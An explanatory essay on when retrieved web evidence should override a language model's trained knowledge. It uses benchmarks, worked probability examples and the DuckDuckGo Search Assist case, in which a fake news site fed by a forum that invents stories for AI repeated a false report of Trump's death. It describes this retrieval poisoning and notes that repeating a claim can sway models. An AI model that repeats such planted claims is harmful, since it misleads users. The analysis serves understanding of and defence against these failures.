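# When retrieved evidence should override what a language model already knows

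## What a model has learned and what it is given to read

A large language model can answer a question from two sources. One is what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The other is text that a search system fetches when the question arrives and gives to the model with the question. The two sometimes disagree, and many systems and benchmarks are built on the assumption that the model should then follow the fetched text. This is often sensible, if only because fetched text can be newer. In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo gave the public an example of a model following fetched text when it should not have.

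DuckDuckGo's AI summary stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, although he was alive. The summary came from Search Assist, an optional feature that DuckDuckGo says scans the web for relevant content, writes a brief answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) lists the two sources for this summary as a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. According to Futurism, the news site that broke the story, the ABC report was about an Ohio man who died of rabies and did not mention Trump.

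The WKNA49 article had no reporting behind it either. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes a fake news site, apparently run largely by AI, that took its story from r/poisonai, a Reddit forum where members invent news for AI systems to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) traces the answer directly to the Reddit posts, but the links in the answer suggest that the story reached it indirectly. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and fixed the result. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, partly blames the AI for combining its sources badly.

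The false claim almost certainly came from the fetched pages, not from anything a model had learned. Dellinger notes that DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on outside models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A model already in public use on June 25 is very unlikely to have learned a story dated June 7. Without the two pages, any of these models would presumably have answered that Trump was alive, or that it had no record of his death.

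But it would have given the same answer if Trump really had died on June 7. Always sticking to the trained answer on questions about a president would have blocked accurate news of his death as well as the hoax.

### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Engineers call these scores logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

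$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and has only two possible tokens, "Canberra" with a logit of 5 and "Sydney" with a logit of 2. The gap of 3 makes Canberra about twenty times as likely ($e^3 \approx 20$), or 95% against 5%. Suppose we then add to the input a web page claiming that Sydney is the capital, and this raises the logit of "Sydney" to 6. Sydney, the wrong answer, now has a probability of 73%, although the model's weights have not changed.

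Training sets the weights. Engineers run enormous amounts of text through the model, and an optimisation procedure adjusts each weight slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Once the model has been trained on enough sentences about Canberra, its weights give "Canberra" a high probability after a question about Australia's capital.

Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. The attention part carries information between tokens. For every token, it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the matches into proportions, and adds up the earlier values in those proportions. This is how the word "Sydney" on a web page can affect an answer many sentences later. The feed-forward part works on each token position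 separately. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that interprets this part as a kind of lookup table, in which certain patterns in the input trigger content that training has stored in the weights.

According to Su, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, most factual knowledge is stored in the weights, particularly those of the feed-forward layers, while text in the input affects the model only through the keys and values that attention computes from it. This is a fair summary of the research, though Zhang and colleagues caution that the division has exceptions within and between layers. Su, Ai and colleagues conclude that models use supplied text less reliably than what they have learned, especially when the two conflict. That is harder to accept as a general rule, because in the DuckDuckGo case the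 model readily followed the supplied text over what must have been a very well-learned fact.

Both parts of each layer add their results to the same running list of numbers, and the model computes the logits from that list at the end. An ordinary transformer therefore has no place where the answer from the weights and the answer from the web page are stored separately for comparison. Arbitration is the step that settles which source determines the answer. In an ordinary model it is implicit, a by-product of how strongly each source affects the logits. Engineers can make it explicit by adding a rule or component that compares the two sources.

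They can also change the weights after the main training. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can teach new facts, and it can teach habits, including the habit of following supplied text or of doubting it. Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so engineers often use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, instead. They freeze an original weight matrix $W$ and train a small correction to it, so that the model computes with

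$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and the two together hold 65,536 numbers, one 256th as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. That makes adapters convenient for changing a model's habits, and also for storing the content of a single document.

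What a model can state from its trained weights alone, with no document supplied, is its parametric knowledge, or memory for short. The test for it is a closed-book answer: put the question with no documents attached and see what comes back. Zhang and colleagues recommend running the same questions under three conditions: weights only, retrieval from a fixed collection, and live retrieval. A comparison of the three separates what the model can do from what information it happened to have. (They count text in the input and outside document stores as further kinds of memory. Research on conflicts between the two sources mostly keeps the word for the weights.)

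### From a question to an answer with sources

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the general name for what Search Assist does. In the standard form that Su and colleagues describe, the system retrieves once and then writes:

1. The user's question becomes a search query, either word for word or after some rewriting.
2. A retriever compares the query with an index of documents, usually cut into passages. Some retrievers match words. Others turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and look for the passages whose numbers lie closest to the query's.
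3. The system takes the best few passages and places them in the model's input, next to the question. These passages are the retrieved evidence.
4. The model generates an answer, token by token, from that combined input.

Some newer systems search again while generating an answer, for instance when the model's probabilities indicate uncertainty about the next token.

The retriever looks for text that is relevant to the query, whether or not that text is true. Futurism's screenshot of the rabies answer shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he died. Hardly any honest page discusses such an event, so a page that asserts it will match the query very well. The loaded wording was probably not essential, however, since AdNews reports that people who asked only whether the president was dead got the same summary.

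Mistakes can enter at other steps too. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system can retrieve irrelevant passages when the way it splits documents is poorly matched to the way it represents them numerically. They also stress that a model may not use a passage even when it is in the input, because models make less use of evidence in the middle of a long input than of evidence near either end.

### Which sources disagree

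A context-memory conflict occurs when the supplied text supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge supports another. The fake Canberra page is an example, and the rabies story most likely was too.

This differs from a conflict among the retrieved passages, though the two are easily confused. Suppose Search Assist had also fetched a report of Trump giving a speech on June 20. Two passages would then have contradicted each other, whatever the model had learned. A policy of trusting retrieved text over memory can't resolve that conflict, because both claims come from retrieved text. The system needs some other way to choose, such as the date or reputation of each page, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it also needs the option of declining to answer. In the actual case, the ABC report was about someone else, so no passage in the input contradicted the false one.

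A model's memory can also be inconsistent with itself, even when no document is involved. The model may give one year when asked when a battle took place, but name the same battle when asked what happened in a different year. Retrieval may well help, but this inconsistency makes context-memory conflict harder to measure, since the closed-book answer that a researcher compares with the text may depend on the question's wording.

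### Two errors and a hundred questions

The closed-book answer and the answer supported by the retrieved text can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. If both are right, the system can use either. If both are wrong, it has to search again or decline to answer. Arbitration matters when only one is right, because the system can then err by keeping a wrong closed-book answer or by replacing a correct one with a wrong answer from the text.

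A harmful override occurs when incorrect supplied text causes a model to replace a correct closed-book answer with a wrong one. A failed update occurs when the model keeps a wrong closed-book answer even though the supplied text gives the right one. Zhang and colleagues open with a physician who asks an AI assistant for the latest treatment and gets a drug that went out of use three years earlier. This is a failed update if the current guideline was in the model's input. If it wasn't, the error was in retrieval, and the model had no conflict between memory and evidence to resolve.

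How often each error occurs has to be measured, but an example with invented numbers can show why the errors matter. In this example, there are 100 questions with one right answer each, and the model's memory and the retrieved evidence each supply one answer to every question.

| | Evidence right | Evidence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | 57 questions: either source will do | 13 questions: following the text is a harmful override |
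| **Memory wrong** | 18 questions: keeping memory is a failed update | 12 questions: neither source helps |

A model that answers from memory alone gets 57 + 13 = 70 right. If the system instead takes the retrieved answer whenever it conflicts with memory, a policy called override-by-default, it gets 57 + 18 = 75 right. The two totals show the net gain of five points, but not that the system corrected 18 wrong answers and replaced 13 correct ones with wrong ones.

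A perfect selector, which always picks the right source when there is one, would score 57 + 13 + 18 = 88. Overriding by default scores 75, and the 13-point gap consists entirely of harmful overrides. Closing the gap takes selective trust, which means following supplied text when it is right and relying on memory when the text is wrong or irrelevant.

A test that measures only whether answers agree with the supplied text can't detect the gap. Such agreement is called context-faithfulness, and it doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Override-by-default is faithful on all 100 questions here and wrong on 25 of them. A benchmark containing only questions whose supplied text is correct would exclude the 13, and override-by-default would look perfect.

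A real selector makes mistakes of its own. Say that it keeps memory in a share $h$ of the 13 questions where it should, and also, wrongly, in a share $f$ of the 18 where it should not. Its score is

$$57 + 13h + 18(1 - f) = 75 + 13h - 18f$$

With $h$ at 60% and $f$ at 20%, the score is 79.2, which recovers about a third of the gap. If $f$ rises to 50%, the score falls to 73.8, which is worse than always following the text. Choosing between the sources by coin flip gives 72.5. In this example, only the evidence is right in 18 cases and only memory is right in 13, so a selector has to be quite good at telling them apart to do better than always following the text.

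## Reasons for letting retrieved evidence win, and the tasks they fit

A system that cannot tell good evidence from bad may well do best by always following the retrieved text, so override-by-default is a reasonable rule to start from. Let $m$ be the model's closed-book answer and $e$ the answer that the retrieved text supports. The rule gives the answer

$$a = \begin{cases} e & \text{if the text supports an answer} \\ m & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

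The choice depends only on whether the text contains an answer, not on who wrote the text, what the question is about, or how well the model knows $m$.

A stricter version requires the model to reply "I don't know" when the text contains no answer, even if it could answer correctly from memory. A lawyer might want this, because an answer from memory comes with no document to check it against.

### Tests that count a false answer as right

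Some benchmarks directly reward letting retrieved evidence win. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) contains about 4,900 questions, each with text attached. About 1,000 of them are multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, paired with several paragraphs of evidence that a language model made up to support a wrong option. One question is about why a tree branch floats on water. Its passage describes iron-like compounds inside wood and early shipbuilders who used magnetised timber. The test counts "Wood is magnetic" as right and "Wood is buoyant" as wrong.

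Without any passage, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, answered 96.3% of these questions correctly. With the false passages, it scored 47.5%, which is the share of questions where it gave the false answer the passage supported. Ming and colleagues call this result a significant gap in faithfulness, since people who read a sample of the passages found the expected answer 95% of the time. If a search assistant retrieved one of these passages for a child who asked why branches float, it would have to give the child a false answer to be marked correct.

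The test is fairer than it sounds, because the prompt told every model to use only the information in the context. A model that answers "buoyant" has ignored that instruction, and its score accurately reflects this. But the score is a poor guide to whether a search assistant will give people true answers, which matters because Ming and colleagues present faithfulness as a condition for using such systems in healthcare, finance and law.

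The other questions in FaithEval fit the stricter version of the rule better. In about 2,400 of them, the passage lacks a detail needed to answer the question, and the only correct answer is "unknown", regardless of what the model remembers. In the remaining 1,500 or so, two documents disagree and the model has to report the conflict.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built a similar test called ConFiQA. They collected facts about well-known subjects, so that models would remember them well, had GPT-4 write accurate descriptions, and then swapped in false names. In one item, the footballer Bobby Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić. The model must name the head of state of Moore's country. "Željko Komšić" is scored as faithful and "Charles III", the true answer, as "stubborn".

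For each model, Bi and colleagues report the share of responses that match the altered text, $P_c$, and the share that match the original fact, $P_o$. From these they compute a reluctance ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{P_o}{P_c + P_o}$$

On the simplest questions, with one altered fact each, Llama 2 7B gave the altered answer 61.5% of the time and the true one 25.6%, so true answers made up about 29% of the two combined. GPT-4o gave the altered answer 12.1% of the time and the true one 56.7%, which raised that share to about 82%. Bi and colleagues conclude that faithfulness tends to decline as models become larger and more advanced. That follows from their numbers, but GPT-4o also gave the true answer more than twice as often as Llama 2 7B.

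Both conclusions can hold because an answer can be faithful to its context and still be false. Faithfulness is also much easier to check than correctness. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step reasoning, defines a faithful step as one in which every claim is directly supported by the references or follows logically from them. A grader can apply that definition without knowing whether the references are true. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) also requires the model to decline when the text lacks the key information. It treats a correct answer in that case as a possible sign that the model used its memory, so a right answer can count against the model. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, acknowledges in its discussion of FaithEval that developers mostly aim for accuracy about the world, while the counterfactual questions call for answers that may be false.

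Evaluators use different parts of FaithEval. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes the counterfactual questions. *Thomson* (2026), an evaluation that relates its tests to legal practice, uses the missing-detail and disagreement questions but not the counterfactual ones. That seems the better choice for legal work, where a model that notices a gap in the case file is more useful than one that will assert anything in the file.

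Researchers also train models to follow the provided context. Si, Zhao and colleagues, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, call faithfulness to that context crucial for reliable information-seeking systems. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model partly by rewarding answers that the context supported "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". The model's score on FaithEval's counterfactual questions rose from 28.2% to 70.4%. Most of that rise did not depend on the special reward, because training on ordinary reading-comprehension questions, with a reward only for matching the answer key, brought the score to 61.8%. The answer key in such exercises comes from the passage, so a model can presumably learn to follow the passage without anyone intending to teach it to.

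Product instructions contain a weaker form of the assumption. A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with its model. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), the prompts it publishes apply to the Claude website and mobile apps, but not to the interface through which developers build on the models. The September 1, 2026 prompt for the model Claude Fable 5.1, published in English under the Korean title *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), gives the end of June as the cutoff for the model's reliable knowledge. On current events and officeholders, Anthropic instructs Claude to give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point the user to web search. Anthropic thus accepts that memory may be outdated, which is a main reason for letting retrieved evidence override it by default, but the prompt contains no rule for a search result that contradicts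 what Claude remembers.

### Four premises

One reason to let retrieved evidence win is that a model's memory goes out of date. For example, Anthropic tells Claude in a prompt to send people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline because an older one, NEDA's, has permanently closed. A model trained on years of web pages that recommend the older helpline might well keep recommending it, and one sentence of supplied text is enough to prevent that.

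Many facts don't change, however. The reason wood floats hasn't changed since any model's training ended, so a newer passage about magnetic wood has no advantage over a model's memory. The first premise therefore gives almost no support to the answers rewarded on FaithEval's counterfactual questions. ConFiQA includes both fixed and changing facts. Bobby Moore died in 1993, so his nationality won't change, but heads of state do change, and the example that Bi and colleagues print still lists Joe Biden as a current head of state among its true facts.

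A defender of the rule can reply that a system often can't tell which facts are stable. Historians correct dates and scientists revise findings, so newer text may be the safer choice even on subjects that look settled. This argument carries some weight for recent research but very little for why wood floats. A model can also usually recognise a question about current events, and Anthropic relies on this in its prompt for Claude. The prompt describes Claude's memory as possibly outdated on such questions, but it has Claude use that memory, not the user's claim, to decide whether song lyrics were first published before 1929 and can therefore be reproduced. A publication date is fixed, and a user who wants the lyrics has a motive to misstate it.

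The second premise is that people can inspect retrieved text. A reader can open a cited page, check its date and author, and decide whether to believe it, which nobody can do with a claim from a model's weights. When DuckDuckGo's summary included the false claim that Trump had died of rabies, its links at least showed reporters where the claim had come from.

But the answer was false despite having two citations. The ABC News report did not support it, which a faithfulness check could have caught. The WKNA49 article did support it but was wrong, so comparing the answer with the article would not have revealed the error.

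A wrong answer with a source may still be better than a wrong answer without one, since the reader has a chance of finding the mistake. But this helps only if the reader opens the source. A lawyer checking a brief probably will, but many people read search summaries to avoid opening the pages. The benefit also comes from showing the source, which a system can do without adopting the source's answer. It could keep the remembered answer and link to the page that disagrees.

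The third premise is about authority. The people who use or run a system may choose which source it should follow, and a model that substitutes its own memory has overruled them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, criticise earlier benchmarks for assuming a single best use of retrieved text. They tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families under three instructions:

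- use only the text, and say "I don't know" if it doesn't help;
- use the text first, and fall back on memory if the text contains nothing relevant;
- use memory first, and turn to the text when unsure.

The middle instruction is to let retrieved evidence override the model's memory by default, and the instruction before it is a stricter version. Wu and colleagues combined each instruction with text that matched the model's memory, text that conflicted with it, and irrelevant text.

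No model scored above 50% overall, but a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all nine combinations. A model that succeeded 90% of the time in each would score about 39% if its mistakes were independent ($0.9^9 \approx 0.39$). The effects of the individual instructions are more informative. Telling a model to use only the text raised accuracy by up to 23 points when the text differed from memory, but lowered it by up to 17 points when retrieval was ideal. In a sample of the questions that a model got wrong only under this instruction, at least half of the errors were "I don't know", although the text contained the answer. With conflicting text, the same instruction lowered accuracy by up to 10 points for Llama models and raised it by almost 20 for Qwen models, so an operator can't assume that it will have the same effect on another model.

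Wu and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to an instruction from factual correctness, and the objection to the third premise rests on that distinction. A user who says "use only this document" has chosen the source the model should follow, but that doesn't make the document true. The reply is that this user only wants to know what is in the document, so whether it is true doesn't matter. That's often right, but it is less convincing when someone other than the person asking chose the source. A clinic may connect a chatbot to its own leaflets, but a patient who asks it about a dose wants the right dose, even if the leaflet is wrong.

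The fourth premise is that models guess when they lack the answer, and even a mediocre web page is likely to be better than a guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). It had earlier reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

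These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so they don't measure how often its memory is right. That matters because an override does harm when it replaces a correct memory. Suppose, with invented totals, that two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first guesses on 59% of the other 30 and the second on 4%, so the first gives about 18 wrong answers and the second about one. When they answer, the first is right about 80% of the time and the second about 98%.

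Overriding the second model's answers would therefore probably reduce accuracy unless the text was extremely reliable. When that model declines to answer, there is no remembered answer to override, so the text can supply one. One argument for trusting the text is that a system may be unable to tell a model's guesses from its knowledge. This argument is fair for a model that guesses as much as Astra does, but weak for a model like Argon. Even for Astra, it depends on how reliable the text is, so the decision should rest on probabilities rather than a fixed rule.

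### The same conflict in five tasks

All four premises depend on the user's task, but most experiments on context-memory conflict have used a single kind of task, in which the model should answer from a passage. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) kept the conflict the same and changed the task.

They began with existing collections of questions that have two or more acceptable answers, each with a supporting passage. To find out which answer a model already held, they asked it in several wordings whether each one was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. This gave each model its own set of questions and, for every question, three kinds of passage:

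1. An agreeing passage supports the answer that the model already holds.
2. A plausible contradiction is the original passage for another acceptable answer.
3. An implausible contradiction is a rewritten version of the agreeing passage. GPT-4o changed it to support an answer that conflicts with common knowledge or logic, and two models checked the result.

One question is about the origin of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributes them to a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradicting passage would attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party.

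Sun and colleagues then used the passages in five tasks:

| Task | Text supplied | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One passage | Copy out the sentence that answers the question |
| Passage only | One passage | Answer from the passage and disregard memory |
| Memory only | One passage | Disregard the passage and answer from memory |
| Passage and memory combined | One contradicting passage | Give both answers and explain the contradiction |
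| Ordinary retrieval | Two passages that disagree | Give both answers and explain the contradiction |

The experiments included five smaller open models and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. In every task except copying, the models chose one or more of four options.

On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory. It scored 71.8% when the passage contradicted its memory implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible, despite an instruction to ignore everything it had been given. Conflict alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, because accuracy fell much further when the contradiction was plausible.

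The fall from 89.2% to 33.7% is good evidence that an instruction to rely on memory often fails, but weaker evidence about how often a model gives up a true answer for a false one. "Correct" on this task means the answer that the model held beforehand, and the plausible passages support answers that the original collections also accept. According to one passage, many residents of the village of Kodimunai work in fishing; according to the other, many work in fields such as IT, medicine and trading. A model that switches from the first answer to the second has not followed the instruction, but it may not have said anything false. The plausible and implausible passages also differ in more than plausibility, because GPT-4o edited only the implausible ones.

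The opposite failure appeared on the passage-only task. Although the prompt told models not to use outside knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Qwen2.5-14B had a larger drop, from 87.4% to 41.6%, though Sun and colleagues call GPT-5.2's the largest among their models. Their broader point still holds, because GPT-5.2 was by far the most capable model in the study and still used memory in a task that excluded it. The copying task was the exception, since contradictions hardly lowered scores there and some models did slightly better with implausible passages.

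Making a model rely more on retrieved text can worsen its performance when it should answer from memory alone. In one variation, Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the passage-only task from 70.2% to 85.5%, but cut its score on the memory-only task from 25.7% to 4.1%. Any method that simply strengthens the influence of retrieved text, whether through the prompt, the choice of tokens or the network itself, risks a similar loss on memory-only tasks.

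Repeating the contradicting passage, without adding any reasons, also helped on the passage-only task and damaged memory less than the explanations did. But in ordinary retrieval, where the model saw both sides, repetition raised the share of wrong answers that gave only the contradicting side from 23.1% to 48.1%. Repetition adds no evidence, so a website that copies a false claim many times could benefit from this tendency.

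Models did poorly on the two tasks that required both answers. When they had to combine a single plausible contradiction with memory, none of the open models gave exactly the right pair more than 2.1% of the time. When they were given both passages, the best open model did so 10.2% of the time. Sun and colleagues report GPT-5.2's result only as an F1 score, which gives partial credit. It scored 59.7 in ordinary retrieval with plausible contradictions. Naming only one of the two right answers gets an F1 of 67, so this score is consistent with a model that usually gives just one answer, which would be a problem for any system meant to show users a disagreement.

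Conflict can also distort the grading of such experiments. Researchers often use one model to judge whether another model's answer matches a reference answer, and the judge must also follow supplied text. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of human annotators on 50 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 between the human annotators and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the annotators.

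One disagreement was about treating a toothache at home. The passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, the tested model repeated this advice, and the reference answer was that home treatment is possible. GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it had been told not to check facts. Most people would welcome that objection from a medical chatbot, but in a grader of faithfulness it is an error that lowers the score of a model that did what the test required. Sun and colleagues suspect that newer judges may be more prone to this error. They tested only GPT-4o in that role, on a small sample, so this remains a guess.

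### Four cases

Letting retrieved evidence override the model's memory by default works best for questions about something like a company's own leave policy. Suppose an employee asks how many days of paid leave they get, and the staff handbook gives 27. The model may remember what is typical elsewhere, but that is irrelevant here. The handbook should win because policies change, the employee can open it to check the answer, the employer chose it as the source, and the model could only guess without it. What the employer writes in the handbook also largely determines what the policy is.

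Even here, the search may fetch last year's handbook, and the rule has no check for that. If the law guarantees more leave than the handbook grants, "What is the policy?" and "What am I entitled to?" have different answers, and the model's knowledge of employment law helps answer the second.

A misprinted drug dose is a much harder case. A hospital leaflet might give 50 mg where the approved label gives 5.0 mg, while the model recalls the label correctly. The leaflet is recent, the chatbot can cite it and the hospital chose it, so three of the four premises favour following it, which would result in a tenfold overdose. The fourth favours the model's memory, because the model can recall the dose without guessing. But always relying on memory for doses would also be dangerous, because regulators revise doses and a model could keep recommending one they had withdrawn.

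The best response is probably to report that the leaflet gives 50 mg, warn that this is ten times the dose the model learned in training, and tell the user to check the label or ask a pharmacist before taking anything. This is faithful to the leaflet without treating either dose as settled. It also requires the model to present two conflicting answers together, which the models in *Task Matters* rarely did.

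Whether a novel's invented history should override a model's memory depends on the question. If a novel has Napoleon win at Waterloo and a reader asks who wins the battle in the book, the model should answer entirely from the text, even though the passage is historically absurd. A failure like GPT-5.2's on the passage-only task does harm in cases like this. If a student asks who won the Battle of Waterloo and the search happens to fetch a page of the same novel, the model should answer entirely from memory. The model has the same text and the same memory in both cases, so a rule that considers only whether the text contains an answer will get one of them wrong.

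A surprising report of a death is a different case, because memory and the retrieved text need not contradict each other. A model whose training ended in the spring can have learned that a president was alive then, but not whether the president is still alive in June. The first premise is strongest here, yet following the newer text produced the error in the DuckDuckGo case. Anthropic's prompt instructs Claude neither to confirm nor deny claims about events after its cutoff that it can't verify without a search. That is sensible for a model with no search results, but Search Assist had results, and the error came from them. Memory can still help a model judge how unusual a claim is and how widely the press would cover it. News organisations around the world would report the death of a sitting president almost at once, so a system that found the story on one obscure site could have searched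 again before repeating it.

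## How much a retrieved claim should change the answer

How much a retrieved page should change the answer depends on how likely each possible answer was before retrieval, and on how likely such a page would be to turn up if its claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given new evidence, combines the two.

Suppose memory supports answer A and a source reports B. The probability that B is true and the source reports B is $P(B)$ times the probability of that report when B is true. The same product for A uses $P(A)$ and the probability of that report when A is true. Dividing the first product by the second gives

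$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{report})}{P(A \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid B)}{P(\text{report} \mid A)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds of B against A after seeing the report. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which come from memory. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely this report is if B is true than if A is true.

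For example, suppose the model's memory assigns a probability of 0.8 to A and 0.02 to each of ten rivals, including B. The prior odds are then 40 to 1 in favor of A over B. Suppose also that the source is right 70% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the ten wrong answers. If B is true, the source reports B with probability 0.7. If A is true, it reports B with probability 0.3/10, or 0.03. The likelihood ratio is about 23, which is strong evidence for B but not enough to overturn odds of 40 to 1.

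To get full probabilities, multiply each prior by the matching likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

| | Prior | Source right 70% of the time | Result | Source right 95% of the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.0240 | 0.55 | 0.80 × 0.005 = 0.0040 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.0140 | 0.32 | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0190 | 0.79 |
| Nine other rivals | 0.18 | 0.18 × 0.03 = 0.0054 | 0.12 | 0.18 × 0.005 = 0.0009 | 0.04 |

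The 95% source has a likelihood ratio of 190, which makes B much more likely than A. A and B would be equally likely if the source were right 80% of the time, which is also memory's confidence in A. These figures match because the number of rivals cancels out when the rivals share the leftover probability evenly and the source's errors are also spread evenly. B then overtakes A exactly when the source's reliability exceeds memory's confidence in A.

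Even the 70% source cuts the probability of A from 0.80 to 0.55, so a system that still answers A should express much less confidence in it. If the question is about a drug dose, a 32% chance that B is right is a good reason to show both answers.

This formula leads to override-by-default if we ignore the prior, giving all eleven answers the same probability, or if we treat the source as infallible. In the first case, B wins as long as the source is right more than one time in eleven. In the second, the likelihood ratio is infinite. A more modest defence of the rule is that the source is more reliable than memory on every question people will ask. That may be true of a staff handbook, and then the rule and the formula pick the same answers. But someone has to check this, and it is much less plausible for the open web.

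The prior also has to account for changes since training. Suppose A held some office when training ended, and about a quarter of such offices have changed hands since. The probability of A should then drop to about 0.6, and each rival's should rise to about 0.04. With these priors, the 70% source makes B more probable than A, at 0.49 to 0.32. The risk that memory is out of date therefore lowers the prior for officeholders, but not for stable facts such as why wood floats.

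### When the source's errors cluster

The example assumed that the source's errors fall evenly on the wrong answers. Real errors often don't. "Sydney" is a much more common wrong answer about Australia's capital than "Hobart". Let $r$ be the source's reliability and $s$ the share of its errors that land on B when B is false. The likelihood ratio of B against A becomes

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)\,s}$$

If errors are spread evenly over ten answers, $s$ is 0.1. If B is a common misconception and accounts for half of the errors, the ratio for the 95% source falls from 190 to 38, and A is again slightly more probable than B, at 0.46 to 0.44. If B accounts for 80% of the errors, the ratio falls to about 24, and the report is only marginally stronger evidence than a report from the 70% source with evenly spread errors.

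The same website then deserves more trust when it reports something else. Suppose 80% of its errors land on B and the rest fall evenly on the other nine wrong answers. A report of C, one of those nine, has a likelihood ratio of 855, because the site very rarely reports C by mistake. A single trust score for each website can't capture this difference.

There is good evidence that language models tend to make the same errors. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that when two models are both wrong, they agree far more often than chance, and that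 more accurate models do so more.

Although these studies looked at models rather than web pages, models now write many web pages, so a retrieved page may well contain the same mistake as the model that reads it. Agreement between the two would then be weak evidence that a claim is true.

### Why free evidence should not hurt

Adding documents sometimes makes a model less accurate. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 suggests that the fault lies in how the model uses the documents, rather than in how many the system retrieved. The theorem states that a rational agent can't lower its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces close forerunners to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

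Let $H_i$ be the possible truths, $E_k$ the possible pieces of evidence, and $u_{ij}$ the utility of choosing act $j$ when $H_i$ is true. Write

$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

for the contribution that act $j$ makes to expected utility in the cases where the evidence is $E_k$. The theorem is then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each piece of evidence, while on the right it picks one act for all of them. An agent that looks can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking, so looking can't make it worse off on average.

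In the running example, an act is an answer, and a right answer has a utility of 1. Without the source, the model answers A and is right 80% of the time. With the 70% source, a Bayesian answers A whatever the source reports and stays at 80%, while override-by-default drops to 70%. With the 95% source, both reach 95%. A Bayesian loses nothing with the weaker source's reports, so override-by-default's ten-point loss comes entirely from how it uses them.

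The theorem assumes that evidence is free, but retrieval takes time and money. The result also holds only on average, so a perfectly rational agent can still be unlucky and retrieve a page that misleads it. The averages use the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that badly overrates a website can lose accuracy by reading it. That is still an error in weighing evidence, though it is hard for the agent to notice.

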